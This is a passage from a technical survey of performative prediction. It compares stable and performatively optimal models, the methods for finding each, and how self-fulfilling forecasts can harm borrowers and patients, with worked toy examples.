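Only the first term depends on θ′, so the best fit is always μ, whatever the forecaster has deployed. Retraining reaches this stable model in one round, however large ε is. Setting θ′ = θ and minimising over θ gives a lower forecast, θ_PO = μ/(1 + ε²). The two risks are

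PR(θ_PS) = ½ε²μ² and PR(θ_PO) = ½ε²μ²/(1 + ε²),

so the stable model's risk is 1 + ε² times as high as it needs to be. Here are some values for μ = 2.

| ε | Stable forecast | Its risk | Optimal forecast | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

At ε = 1, the optimal forecast is half the true average. This error adds ½ to the loss, but the calmer market reduces the loss due to noise from 2 to ½.

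The excess-risk bound doesn't apply here because no finite L_z is large enough. The slope of squared loss grows without limit as the outcome moves away from the forecast, and a normal distribution has no largest or smallest value. With squared loss, the bound requires a limited range of outcomes, as in the coin example.

### When every model is stable

In the other example, each case has a positive feature x, whose distribution never changes. The outcome y follows an exponential distribution with mean θx, and the loss is ½(y − θ′x)². The available models are all θ from 0 upwards. An exponential distribution's variance is the square of its mean, so

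DPR(θ, θ′) = ½(θ − θ′)²E[x²] + ½θ²E[x²].

The first term is zero when θ′ = θ, so every model is the best fit to its own data and retraining never changes the model. Performative risk is ½θ²E[x²]. (The paper's formula omits the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.) Only θ = 0 is optimal, because all outcomes are then zero and the model predicts them perfectly. If x is always 1, the model θ = 10 is as stable as the optimal one but has a risk of 50 instead of 0.

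Miller and colleagues admit this is a toy problem, but they think many real predictions are partly self-fulfilling in the same way. For example, telling students they are unlikely to do well in an exam may discourage them from studying and so lead to low marks.

More thorough checks on the same data wouldn't necessarily help. Perdomo considers tests that use the features, the forecast and the outcome, and are meant to distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated by drawing from the forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecaster that passes a suitable set of these tests is performatively stable. But, as with calibration, a forecaster can pass every bounded test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

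### What makes the excess risk large

In all these examples, the excess risk is the gain from steering minus the added risk from a worse fit to the current data. For a move from the stable model to the optimal one, the gain is DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) − PR(θ_PO) and the added risk is DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) − PR(θ_PS).

| Example | Stable → optimal | Gain from steering | Cost in fit | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
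| Coin, μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 | 0.267 → 0.4 | 0.0267 | 0.0178 | 0.0089 |
| Buses, R = 10 | 0 → 10 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Growing noise, μ = 2, ε = 1 | 2 → 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every model stable, x = 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At an interior stable model, the slope of performative risk equals the shift term, s. If performative risk is an upward-curving parabola with second derivative κ, its minimum is s²/(2κ) below its value at the stable model. This formula gives the exact excess risk for the coin, the growing noise and the exponential outcomes. With growing noise, s and κ are both 2, so the excess is 1. The formula also explains the form of the general bound, since s is at most L_zε.

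For the bus company, however, the shift term is also zero at zero buses, so a small experiment there would suggest that nothing is wrong, even though a large increase in service would make a profit.

### Losses without strong convexity

Both bounds become infinite when γ is zero. This is the case for the airline, because its revenue is linear in its price when demand is fixed. Perdomo and colleagues handle such convex losses by adding a penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from a reference model θ₀. If no two models are more than 1 apart and ε is below 1, some choice of α makes retraining converge to a model whose excess risk under the original loss is at most of order √ε/(1 − ε).

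The sharper excess-risk bound improves this result. The penalty makes the loss α-strongly convex, so the model that retraining finds is within (L_zε)²/(2α) of the lowest penalised risk. The penalty itself is never more than α/2. The total excess is therefore at most

(L_zε)²/(2α) + α/2,

which equals L_zε if the bank chooses α = L_zε. Retraining also needs α to be above εβ to be sure of converging. If that requires a larger α, the guarantee is still proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, this is the difference between a guarantee of order 0.1 and one of order 0.01.

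### Data with memory

So far, each model has had a single distribution of its own. Kehrenberg and colleagues report a version of the distance bound, due to Brown and colleagues, for populations that adapt gradually. The next distribution then depends both on the deployed model and on the current distribution, with sensitivity ε to each. If the bank keeps one model for long enough, the data settle down, and the question becomes how far the stable model is from the one with the lowest long-run risk. The bound is

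2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)).

The extra factor arises because old changes persist. Suppose two models are a distance d apart and their long-run distributions are w apart. One more period doesn't change these distributions, so w is at most εw + εd, which gives w ≤ εd/(1 − ε). The long-run sensitivity is therefore at most ε/(1 − ε). Using it in place of ε in the original proof divides the distance bound by 1 − ε and the excess-risk bound by (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.5, memory doubles the distance bound and quadruples the excess-risk bound. At ε = 0.9, it multiplies them by 10 and 100.

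### Bounds for robust training

A bank with few records may doubt that they represent its borrowers. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) studies a bank that prepares for the worst plausible data. An imagined adversary can replace each record ξ with another record ζ, but incurs a penalty of λ‖ξ − ζ‖². The robust loss is the highest value of ℓ(ζ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ζ‖² that the adversary can achieve.

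Under their assumptions, the stable and optimal models for this robust loss are at most 2εL/γ apart, and their risks differ by at most 2(εL)²/γ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the robust loss in the data. The proof follows the same steps as before, but when it bounds the risk difference, it drops the term for how much worse the optimal model fits the stable model's data. Keeping that term reduces the bound to a quarter of its size, (εL)²/(2γ).

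Their estimate of L is also much larger than necessary. For a loss that is linear in the data with slope 1, records at most 1 apart and a constant λ of 30, their formula gives L = 121, but L is actually 1. The adversary moves a record only as long as the added loss covers the added penalty, so the robust loss is never more sensitive to the data than the original loss. Robust training with a constant λ therefore needn't weaken the guarantee.

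The credit-scoring simulation compares the accuracy of models from robust and ordinary training after applicants respond. It doesn't compute the optimal model, so it can't show how close the bounds are to the actual excess risk.

Wang and colleagues describe the distance between the stable and optimal models as irreducible and independent of the algorithm. This is true in the sense that no algorithm for reaching the stable model can bring it closer to the optimal one. But a bank that can learn how its borrowers respond doesn't have to settle for a stable model.

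## How can performative risk itself be minimised?

To minimise performative risk, a bank has to compare entries on the diagonal of the table, but each deployment gives it data for only one row. Without some assumption about how people respond, the bank can learn nothing from those data about the performative risk of any other model.

The problem would be much easier with a reliable simulation of the population. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that simple retraining inside the simulation would work well, but retraining would still lead to a stable model at best. A simulation would help more by letting the bank calculate as many diagonal entries as it liked and pick the lowest. Without one, the bank has to learn from its deployments how the population responds, and it generally needs fewer deployments if it can assume more.

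### When performative risk is convex

Performative risk is easiest to minimise when it is convex, because a bank that keeps moving downhill then can't get stuck above the lowest point. A convex loss doesn't guarantee a convex performative risk. For example, if DPR(θ, θ′) = −θθ′, every row and column of the table is a straight line, but the diagonal, which is the performative risk, is −θ² and bends downward.

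Miller and colleagues add a condition called mixture dominance, which compares two populations for any pair of models. The first population responds to the average of the two models. In the second, half the people respond to one model and half to the other. Mixture dominance requires every model's expected loss to be no higher on the first population than on the second, and likewise for unequal weights. This makes every column of the table convex.

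**Theorem.** If mixture dominance holds, the distribution map is ε-sensitive, and the loss is β-smooth in the data and γ-strongly convex in the parameters, then performative risk is convex with constant γ − 2εβ.

The constant is a lower bound on the curvature, so performative risk is convex if ρ is at most ½, which is half the threshold for retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner print the constant as β − 2εγ, but this must be a mistake, since the constant should equal γ when people don't respond.

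To prove the theorem, let r be the distance between two models θ and θ′. We go from PR(θ) to PR(θ′) in two steps, first changing the data and then the evaluated model.

- *Changing the data.* By mixture dominance, DPR(θ′, θ) is at least PR(θ) + ∇₁DPR(θ, θ)·(θ′ − θ).
- *Changing the evaluated model.* By strong convexity, PR(θ′) is at least DPR(θ′, θ) + ∇₂DPR(θ′, θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)r².
- *Correcting the gradient.* The second move uses a gradient on the data from θ′. By smoothness and sensitivity, using the data from θ instead changes this gradient by at most εβr, which changes the bound by at most εβr².

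Together, these give

PR(θ′) ≥ PR(θ) + ∇PR(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + ½(γ − 2εβ)r².

In the coin example, the chance of repayment is linear in θ, so the average of two models produces exactly the mixture of their data. With β = γ = 2 and a positive ε, the theorem gives a curvature of 2 − 4ε, which is exact. If ε is between ½ and 1, retraining still converges, but performative risk bends downward.

*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) replaces strong convexity with weaker conditions that need to hold only on the data from the optimal model. However, its main theorems also assume that the optimal model is stable. If a bank's optimal model is the only stable one, the bank may not need a new method, because retraining would find that model whenever it converges.

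### Convexity under strong feedback

For some populations, performative risk is convex however strongly people respond. Suppose that deploying a model shifts or stretches a fixed distribution by an amount that is linear in θ. Such distributions form a location-scale family. The simplest case is a pure shift,

z = z₀ + Aθ,

where z₀ comes from the fixed distribution and the matrix A describes the response. Performative risk is then the average of ℓ(z₀ + Aθ; θ). If the loss is convex in the data and parameters together, this average is convex for any A, because substituting a linear function into a convex one leaves it convex.

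For example, let z be normally distributed with mean εθ and variance 1, and let the loss be ½(z − θ)². Then

PR(θ) = ½ + ½(1 − ε)²θ².

At ε = 3, every round of retraining triples θ, but performative risk is ½ + 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Miller and colleagues also describe forecasting an election margin, where predicting a large margin may discourage people from voting. If the forecast is linear in its parameters and the voters' response adds a linear shift to the margin, performative risk under squared loss is convex however large the shift is.

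Their general result uses γ_z, the strong convexity of the loss in the data, and s, which measures the least that the data move per unit change in the parameters. Performative risk has a curvature of at least the larger of

γ − β²/γ_z and γ − 2εβ + γ_z s².

The first expression doesn't contain ε. The bus company's data also shift linearly, but its loss is linear in the number of passengers, so γ_z is zero and neither expression helps. That is why the company's performative risk could bend downward.

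### Searching with losses alone

Even if performative risk is convex, the bank can't calculate its slope, because the shift term depends on how people respond. Derivative-free methods estimate the slope from the losses of slightly altered models. One version, for a model with d parameters, works as follows.

1. Choose a random direction u of length 1.
2. Deploy θ + δu, where δ is a small number, and measure the loss.
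3. Use (d/δ)·PR(θ + δu)·u as an estimate of the gradient, and take a small step against it.

In the coin example with ε = 0.25, the stable model is 0.267. With δ = 0.1, deploying 0.367 gives a slope estimate of 1.71, and deploying 0.167 gives −1.97. Their average is −0.133, exactly the slope of performative risk at the stable model. But each estimate is more than ten times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign.

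This noise makes the search slow. For a model with d parameters, reaching an excess risk of Δ takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples, which is about a million for 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01. If performative risk isn't convex, the search may also end at a local minimum.

### Estimating the shift term

Derivative-free search reduces the whole dataset from each deployment to a single loss. Performative gradient descent, the method of Izzo and colleagues, uses more of the data. It assumes that D(θ) has a known form with a few unknown quantities f(θ), such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model. After some initial steps that use only the fit term, each round has four parts.

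1. Deploy the current model and estimate f from the resulting data.
2. Compare recent changes in f with recent changes in θ to estimate how f responds to the model.
3. Calculate the shift term from this response and the known form of the distribution.
4. Add the fit term and take a step downhill.

The airline's average demand is 18 − 1.5p at a price of p. It sells 12 tickets at a price of 4 and 10.5 at a price of 5, so it can infer that raising the price by 1 loses 1.5 sales. At a price of 5, the fit term is −10.5, which is the change in loss per unit of price if demand stayed fixed. The shift term is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. The sum is −3, so the airline should raise its price. At a price of 6, the terms are −9 and 9, which cancel, so the airline stops there, at the best price. If it had used only the fit term, it would have kept raising the price until it reached the stable price of 12.

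With one parameter, two prices were enough. In general the method needs at least as many earlier models as there are parameters, which would be a very large number for a large model. Izzo and colleagues count only the number of deployments, because they assume it is easy to collect more data from a model once it is deployed. Zhao points out that their proof of convergence assumes convex performative risk, which is hard to verify.

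Later work keeps the same idea. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, extend the method to populations that take time to adapt. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also takes the loss and the family of distributions as known, and estimates how the distribution's parameters depend on the model. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a gradient estimator for populations whose data are a transformation of a fixed distribution. It also covers an algorithm that finds optimal models in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

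### Learning the response first

Miller and colleagues propose first learning how the data respond to the model, then choosing the model. For a pure shift, z = z₀ + Aθ, their method has four steps.

1. Deploy n random models and record one data point from each.
2. Estimate A by least squares, as the linear shift that best explains these data.
3. Deploy the zero model n times. Since Aθ is then zero, this gives n examples of z₀.
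4. Simulate the data for any model θ by adding the estimated shift to these examples, and pick the model with the lowest average loss on its own simulated data.

The last step happens offline, so the bank can compare as many models as it likes. The bus company, for example, might run 1 and then 2 buses per hour and find 0.75 and 1.5 passengers per bus. From these two trials it could calculate a loss of −0.25θ² for any number θ of buses per hour and see that the maximum of 10 is best. It could do so even after retraining had cut the service to nothing.

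If performative risk is strongly convex and the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the method needs on the order of d/Δ samples under some further regularity conditions. For 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples instead of a million. The method needs fewer samples because the excess risk near the minimum of a curved function is proportional to the square of the error in the slope. After n samples, the error in the estimate of A and the resulting error in the slope of performative risk are both roughly proportional to √(d/n), so the excess risk is roughly proportional to d/n.

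The first stage may be hard to justify, since a bank would have to score real applicants with random weights. The bank could use fewer random models by collecting more data from each. With enough data, d + 1 well-chosen models would determine a linear shift.

### How the methods compare in experiments

Miller and colleagues compared derivative-free search and the two-stage method with greedy and lazy gradient descent, two methods for finding a stable model. They ran every method 50 times in each setting.

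The first test was a regression with 20 parameters. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the deployed model shifted all outcomes by the same amount. At ε = 0.01, greedy and lazy gradient descent found a stable model whose performative risk was close to the minimum. At ε = 100, they made no progress. Derivative-free search did better but was slow, and the two-stage method worked about as well as it had at ε = 0.01.

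This follows from the set-up. The features average zero and the model has no constant term, so it can't fit a shift that is the same for everyone. The stable model therefore has the same weights whatever ε is, and the shift adds an average of ε²/2 to its loss. This is 0.00005 at ε = 0.01 and 5,000 at ε = 100, while the noise adds 0.005 in both cases.

The second test used the credit-scoring simulation. At ε = 0.0001, where performative risk is provably convex, the two methods that target performative risk produced significantly more accurate models than gradient descent. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, whereas derivative-free search hadn't fully converged after a million. At ε = 100, where no guarantee applies, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate. Greedy and lazy gradient descent barely improved after 10,000 samples, and Miller and colleagues couldn't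 get derivative-free search to work despite extensive tuning.

They take the result at ε = 0.0001 as further evidence that stable models have much higher performative risk than optimal ones, but a more likely explanation is that gradient descent had not yet reached the stable model. Their settings make a large difference in risk unlikely. They limited the length of the parameter vector to 10, so L_z is at most 10, and their penalty on large weights makes γ at least 0.002. The excess-risk bound from the last section, (L_zε)²/(2γ), is then at most 0.00025, while a forecast of 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69.

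The two-stage method also had an advantage in both tests, because the simulated people responded in exactly the linear way that it assumes.

### When the assumed response is wrong

Real people may not respond linearly. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study what happens when a deployer fits a possibly wrong model of the response and then optimises as if it were true. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary of the result, the excess risk is at most a misspecification error plus a statistical error. The statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n samples, but more data doesn't reduce the misspecification error, which comes from the assumed form of the response.

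Suppose demand for an airline's tickets at price p is 27e^(−p/6), but the airline assumes that demand falls in a straight line. The best price is 6, which earns 59.6. If the airline tests prices of 4 and 8 and draws a line through the results, it chooses a price of 6.11 and loses almost nothing. If it tests prices of 1 and 3, it chooses 4.03 and earns 55.6, about 7% less than the best price would earn. Collecting more data at 1 and 3 wouldn't help, but testing a price near 6 would.

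Lin and Zrnic conclude that even a wrong model can be far better than a method that assumes nothing about the response, as long as it isn't too wrong. The advantage is greatest when data are scarce. With enough data, a method without misspecification error would do better.

### Reusing each observed distribution

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* assumes neither convexity nor a particular form of response. It treats the search as a bandit problem, which involves repeatedly choosing among options with unknown rewards. The goal is low performative regret, the sum of PR(θₜ) − PR(θ_PO) over all deployments. This is more demanding than the regret in no-regret learning, because the comparison model is evaluated on the data it would have produced itself.

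In an ordinary bandit problem, trying one option reveals only that option's reward. A deployed model reveals a whole row of the table, which also helps to locate other diagonal entries. If the loss is L_z-Lipschitz in the data, then

|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ L_zε‖θ − θ′‖,

since both terms evaluate θ′ and only the data differ.

For the invented borrowers, whose default rate is 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p, ε is 0.5 and L_z is 1. Suppose the bank deploys a forecast of 20% and its loss is 0.22. A forecast of 100% would have a loss of 0.7 on the same data, so its performative risk is at least 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3. This is higher than 0.22, so the bank can rule out that forecast without trying it. The same calculation rules out every forecast above 90%.

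If the bank used only the loss of 0.22, it would also have to allow for the loss changing with the forecast at a rate of up to 2. Its lower limit for the 100% forecast would then be 0.22 − 2.5 × 0.8 = −1.78, which is too low to rule anything out.

The full algorithm also allows for sampling error and keeps exploring the models that it can't yet rule out. After T deployments, its regret is at most of order

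√T + (L_zε)^(k/(k+2)) · T^((k+1)/(k+2)),

ignoring logarithms. Here k is the zooming dimension, which reflects how many models are nearly optimal and is at most the number of parameters. If people don't respond, ε is zero and only √T remains. Otherwise, a large k makes progress very slow. At k = 10, the second term's contribution to average regret falls as T^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many deployments.

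Zhao objects that the search has to explore the entire space of models, which is often infeasible. Knowing the form of the data's response to the model helps here too. For linear shifts, a different algorithm in the same paper achieves regret of order √T, still without assuming convexity.

### Policies that change their environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of its environment. In performative reinforcement learning, the environment responds to the policy. For example, pedestrians may cross the road differently once they know how self-driving cars behave. Earlier methods retrained the policy until it was stable. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

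Their method is a form of derivative-free search.

1. Alter the current policy slightly in many random directions. For each direction, test the change and its opposite, and let the environment respond to each altered policy.
2. Estimate the gradient from the differences in reward.
3. In each state, find the action that the gradient favors most, and shift some probability towards it.

Every action has a minimum probability, so the altered policies are always valid. Reaching an error of Δ takes on the order of Δ⁻⁴ log(1/Δ) policy evaluations. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times as many evaluations, each of which requires the environment to respond to a different policy.

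The guarantee also depends on a bonus for random behavior. If the bonus is large enough relative to the environment's response, any policy that no small change can improve is optimal for reward plus bonus, but a different policy may earn a higher reward without the bonus.

For some environments, no bonus is large enough. With 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous one's), Chen and Huang's formula requires the sensitivity of the transition probabilities to be below about 0.0000007, even if rewards don't respond and the agent visits all states equally often. The method may well work beyond this range, and in their simulation it outperformed retraining both with and without the bonus.

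### Why the optimum can be hard to compute

In strategic classification, the optimal model can be hard to find even if the bank knows exactly how applicants will respond. Suppose there are finitely many applicant profiles, and the bank decides which to accept. Applicants can switch to another profile at a known cost, and the bank wants its decisions to be as accurate as possible after they switch. As Anagnostides and colleagues recount, Hardt and others proved in 2016 that finding the best set of decisions is NP-hard. A fast method for this would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

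The bank might settle for a local optimum, where no change to the decision on a single profile would improve accuracy. It could search by changing one decision at a time, as long as each change improves accuracy. This search must end, because there are finitely many sets of decisions, but it could take exponentially many steps. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a local optimum is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a large class of local search problems with no known fast method that solves them all.

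The proof starts from a network of nodes joined by weighted links. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that moving any one node wouldn't increase the total weight of the links between the groups. The proof translates this task into the bank's problem by making each node a profile that the bank should reject. Each link has a good applicant, who can imitate the profile at either end, and a more common bad applicant, who can imitate the good applicant's original profile. The bank therefore does best to reject that original profile.

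The bank can then accept the good applicant only by accepting at least one of the two nodes. Suppose accepting the applicant raises accuracy by 2w, where w is the link's weight, and accepting a node lowers it by the total weight of that node's links. A link then contributes 2w − w = w if one end is accepted, 2w − 2w = 0 if both are, and 0 if neither is. The bank's accuracy therefore depends on the total weight of the links between accepted and rejected nodes, and a local optimum for the bank is a local optimum for the network.

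Both hardness results assume that the bank can accept any set of profiles and that switching costs can form complicated patterns. They don't rule out fast methods for more regular problems, such as a linear shift in outcomes under squared loss, where performative risk is convex.

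## Is a model with low performative risk, or a stable one, a good model?

Even if a bank could easily find both its stable model and its optimal model, it would still have to decide which to deploy, and it might have good reason to deploy neither. Both definitions are based on a model's loss, which usually measures prediction errors or the deployer's own costs, while borrowers may care about something else.

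### Learning about people or changing them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk to separate the gain from knowing people better (learning) from the gain from changing them (steering). The split holds however people respond to the model.

Suppose a video platform forecasts whether a viewer will choose music or cooking next. The viewer chooses music 60% of the time, so the best forecast is 60%, with an expected squared loss of 0.24. If the platform forecasts 90% instead, it fills the viewer's home page with music, and after a few months the viewer does choose music 90% of the time. The 90% forecast has a loss of 0.33 on the original data, but the change in the viewer's taste lowers it to 0.09. The platform's forecasts are now much more accurate, although it has learned nothing about what the viewer originally liked. The loss is the same whether the viewer enjoys the extra music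 or misses the cooking.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives less innocent examples. A platform could reward video makers for being consistent, to make their audiences more predictable, or recommend addictive videos.

### How far can a firm steer?

The same paper proposes a measure of a firm's ability to steer. Let z(u) be person u's data at present and z_f(u) the data that would follow if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new model. The firm's performative power is

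P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

P is the most that the firm can change people's data on average. The investigator chooses whose data to look at and how to measure distance. The data might be the time viewers spend on extreme political videos, or the length and style of the videos that video makers produce. The effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P, so the investigator doesn't need to know the firm's aims or define its market.

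Power limits how much a firm can gain by planning for people's response. Let θ_SL be the best fit to data from some earlier model φ. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4L_zP.

To prove this, we compare the two models on φ's data, where θ_SL does at least as well, and then move each model to its own data. No action moves the data further than P from their present state, so any two models' distributions are at most 2P apart. Each move therefore changes the loss by at most 2L_zP, and the two together by at most 4L_zP. If φ is the model now in use, its data are the present state, so each move covers at most P and the bound falls to 2L_zP. With yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, L_z is 1, so a firm with a power of 0.01 could gain at most 0.02 and might as well fit its current data. A powerful firm may still gain little, because it may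 only be able to change people in ways that don't affect its loss.

Competition can reduce each firm's power. Hardt and colleagues consider C firms with the same loss function. Each person responds to only one firm, chosen at random. Every firm minimises its own performative risk, but as C grows, a symmetric equilibrium between the firms approaches a model that is stable for the market as a whole.

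We can see this in the coin example. If C banks forecast repayment for all applicants, each bank controls only ε/C of the total influence, and in equilibrium they all choose

θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/C).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a single bank chooses the optimal model, 0.4. Two competing banks choose 0.32, ten choose 0.276, and as the number of banks grows, their choice approaches the stable model, 0.267. If the ten banks colluded, they would choose 0.4 again. Competition can therefore produce stability, even if every bank would steer the data if it could.

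### The case for accurate forecasts

A stable model has several advantages. No available model would better predict the data that results from deploying it, so people who rely on its forecasts are not being misled for the deployer's benefit. The deployer has no reason to retrain. And nobody chose the model for its effect on people, whereas an optimal model's forecasts may be deliberately exaggerated, as in the coin example.

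Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass demanding tests of accuracy however people respond, as long as the forecasts affect only outcomes and not features. A test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and forecast p, with values between −1 and 1. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. A test that always equals 1 checks the overall average, which is all that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked for. A test that equals 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else checks the forecasts for smokers.

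One method for passing many tests at once works as follows.

1. For each new person, look at past forecasting errors, giving more weight to similar people who received similar forecasts.
2. Choose the forecast at which these weighted errors cancel out. If no forecast achieves this, choose 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the errors.
3. After n people, pick one of the n forecasting rules at random for each future case.

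For a million people and 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 99% probability that the average error on every test is at most about 0.022. If the tests include suitable ones for the rival models, the forecaster is also approximately stable under squared loss.

However, such forecasts can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of 50% or less makes the actual chance one percentage point higher than the forecast, and a forecast above 50% makes it one point lower, so no fixed forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1% is right on average, and no continuous test can distinguish the two forecasts well enough to detect much error. This forecaster's performative risk is about 0.25, almost the worst possible (a forecast of 49% has a risk of 0.2501). Forecasting 0% or 100% would have a risk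 of only 0.01.

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a small bank will fail. A forecast of 0% gives the bank a 1% chance of failing, and a forecast of 100% gives it a 99% chance. These two forecasts have the same performative risk, and both are optimal. The stable forecast gives the bank about a one-half chance of failing. Depositors would strongly prefer some of these forecasts to others, but neither performative risk nor stability takes that preference into account.

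### Accurate models that harm patients

A self-fulfilling forecast can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It treats only those with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

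Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patients are split evenly between the two kinds of tumor. Suppose also that the hospital used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 60%.

| Tumor | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

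Average survival falls from 60% to 50%, yet the model seems to improve. Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the new policy widened the gap between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out exactly when this happens in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a fixed mix of patients. The old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only the group whose forecast is above a threshold.

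- If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely (or no less likely) in both groups, the AUC can't fall after deployment.
- The model does harm if the new policy takes treatment away from a group that it helps, or gives it to a group that it hurts.

Neither condition includes the model's accuracy on past data, so a good validation study doesn't rule out harm. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the effects did not differ much between the groups.

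A helpful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose a model predicts a heart attack rate of 10% for a high-risk group and 5% for a low-risk group of equal size, and doctors then treat the high-risk group, lowering its rate to 6%. The overall rate falls from 7.5% to 5.5%, but the AUC also falls, from 0.59 to 0.52. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such models focused on predictive performance, and monitoring that alone would not catch this mistake.

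A calibration check would reveal that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% of them now survive. But in this setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment must have left each group's survival rate unchanged. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, since any change it made to treatment had no effect.

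Their analysis covers a single deployment, without retraining. If the hospital retrains on the new data, the model will forecast 70% and 30%. Each forecast stays on the same side of the 60% threshold, so treatment doesn't change and both forecasts are now exactly right. The model is stable, and the calibration check no longer produces a warning.

This model is also optimal under squared loss, with a performative risk of 0.21 in each group. Patients with fast-growing tumors would be treated only if the model forecast a survival chance above 60% for them. Only 50% would then survive, so the loss for that group would be at least 0.26. A deployer who looked for an optimal model instead of a stable one would therefore keep the same harmful model.

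The theorems depend on the simple setting. In practice, doctors usually treat some patients and not others before they start using a model, and models use many features. The example still shows that a model can be stable, optimal and calibrated while its patients do worse than they did without it.

### What low performative risk can cost other people

The argument for the optimal model is that it minimises the loss the deployer will actually incur, and earlier examples showed how high that loss can be with a stable model. But the deployer's loss may leave out harm to everyone else.

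Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study this for repeated forecasts of a single yes-or-no outcome. Let θ be the distance of the forecast from 50%, and s the distance of the actual chance from 50% if forecasts had no influence. The actual distance is

αθ + (1 − |α|)s,

where α is positive if forecasts are partly self-fulfilling and negative if they are partly self-defeating. They compare a forecaster who minimises performative risk with a naive one who always predicts the last average observed. In the long run, the naive forecaster settles on the stable forecast.

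The table shows both for an event that would have a 60% chance without any influence (s = 0.1), assuming past outcomes have no lasting effect.

| α | Model | Forecast | Actual chance | Change from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Stable | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.25 | Optimal | 65% | 61.25% | +1.25 points |
| −0.25 | Stable | 56% | 56% | −4 points |
| −0.25 | Optimal | 55% | 56.25% | −3.75 points |

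When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the optimal model gives exaggerated forecasts, which push the event's chance further from 50%. If α is ½ or more, it always forecasts 0% or 100%. With α = ½, an event that would have had a 51% chance ends up at 75.5% and one that would have had a 49% chance ends up at 24.5%, so a difference of two percentage points becomes a difference of 51.

When forecasts are self-defeating, the stable one of the two models changes the event's probability more. A deployer who wants to leave people as they are therefore can't rely on stability.

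Whether the change is good depends on the case. Tsoy and colleagues discuss a company that estimates how often its drug works, where a placebo effect makes the estimate partly self-fulfilling. In the first pair of rows, the optimal estimate of 65% raises the cure rate slightly, which is good for patients. But an accurately labelled rival drug that cures 63% would look worse, even though it is better. If a traffic service updates its forecasts faster than drivers can respond, and the forecasts strongly influence drivers, minimising long-run loss can make traffic swing back and forth between two roads.

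All this assumes a single binary outcome and a linear response. Most smooth responses are roughly linear when the influence is weak, so the direction of these effects may well hold more generally, but their sizes probably don't.

A model can also burden people who are trying to satisfy it. In an example by Hardt and colleagues, a bank approves applicants who reach a threshold score. Suppose applicants with a score of 50 have an even chance of repaying, and the chance rises with the score. Each applicant is willing to pay for up to 10 extra points to get a loan, but the extra points don't make repayment any more likely. If the bank sets the threshold at 50, everyone who started between 40 and 50 also gets a loan. The optimal threshold is 60, which admits exactly those who started at 50 or above.

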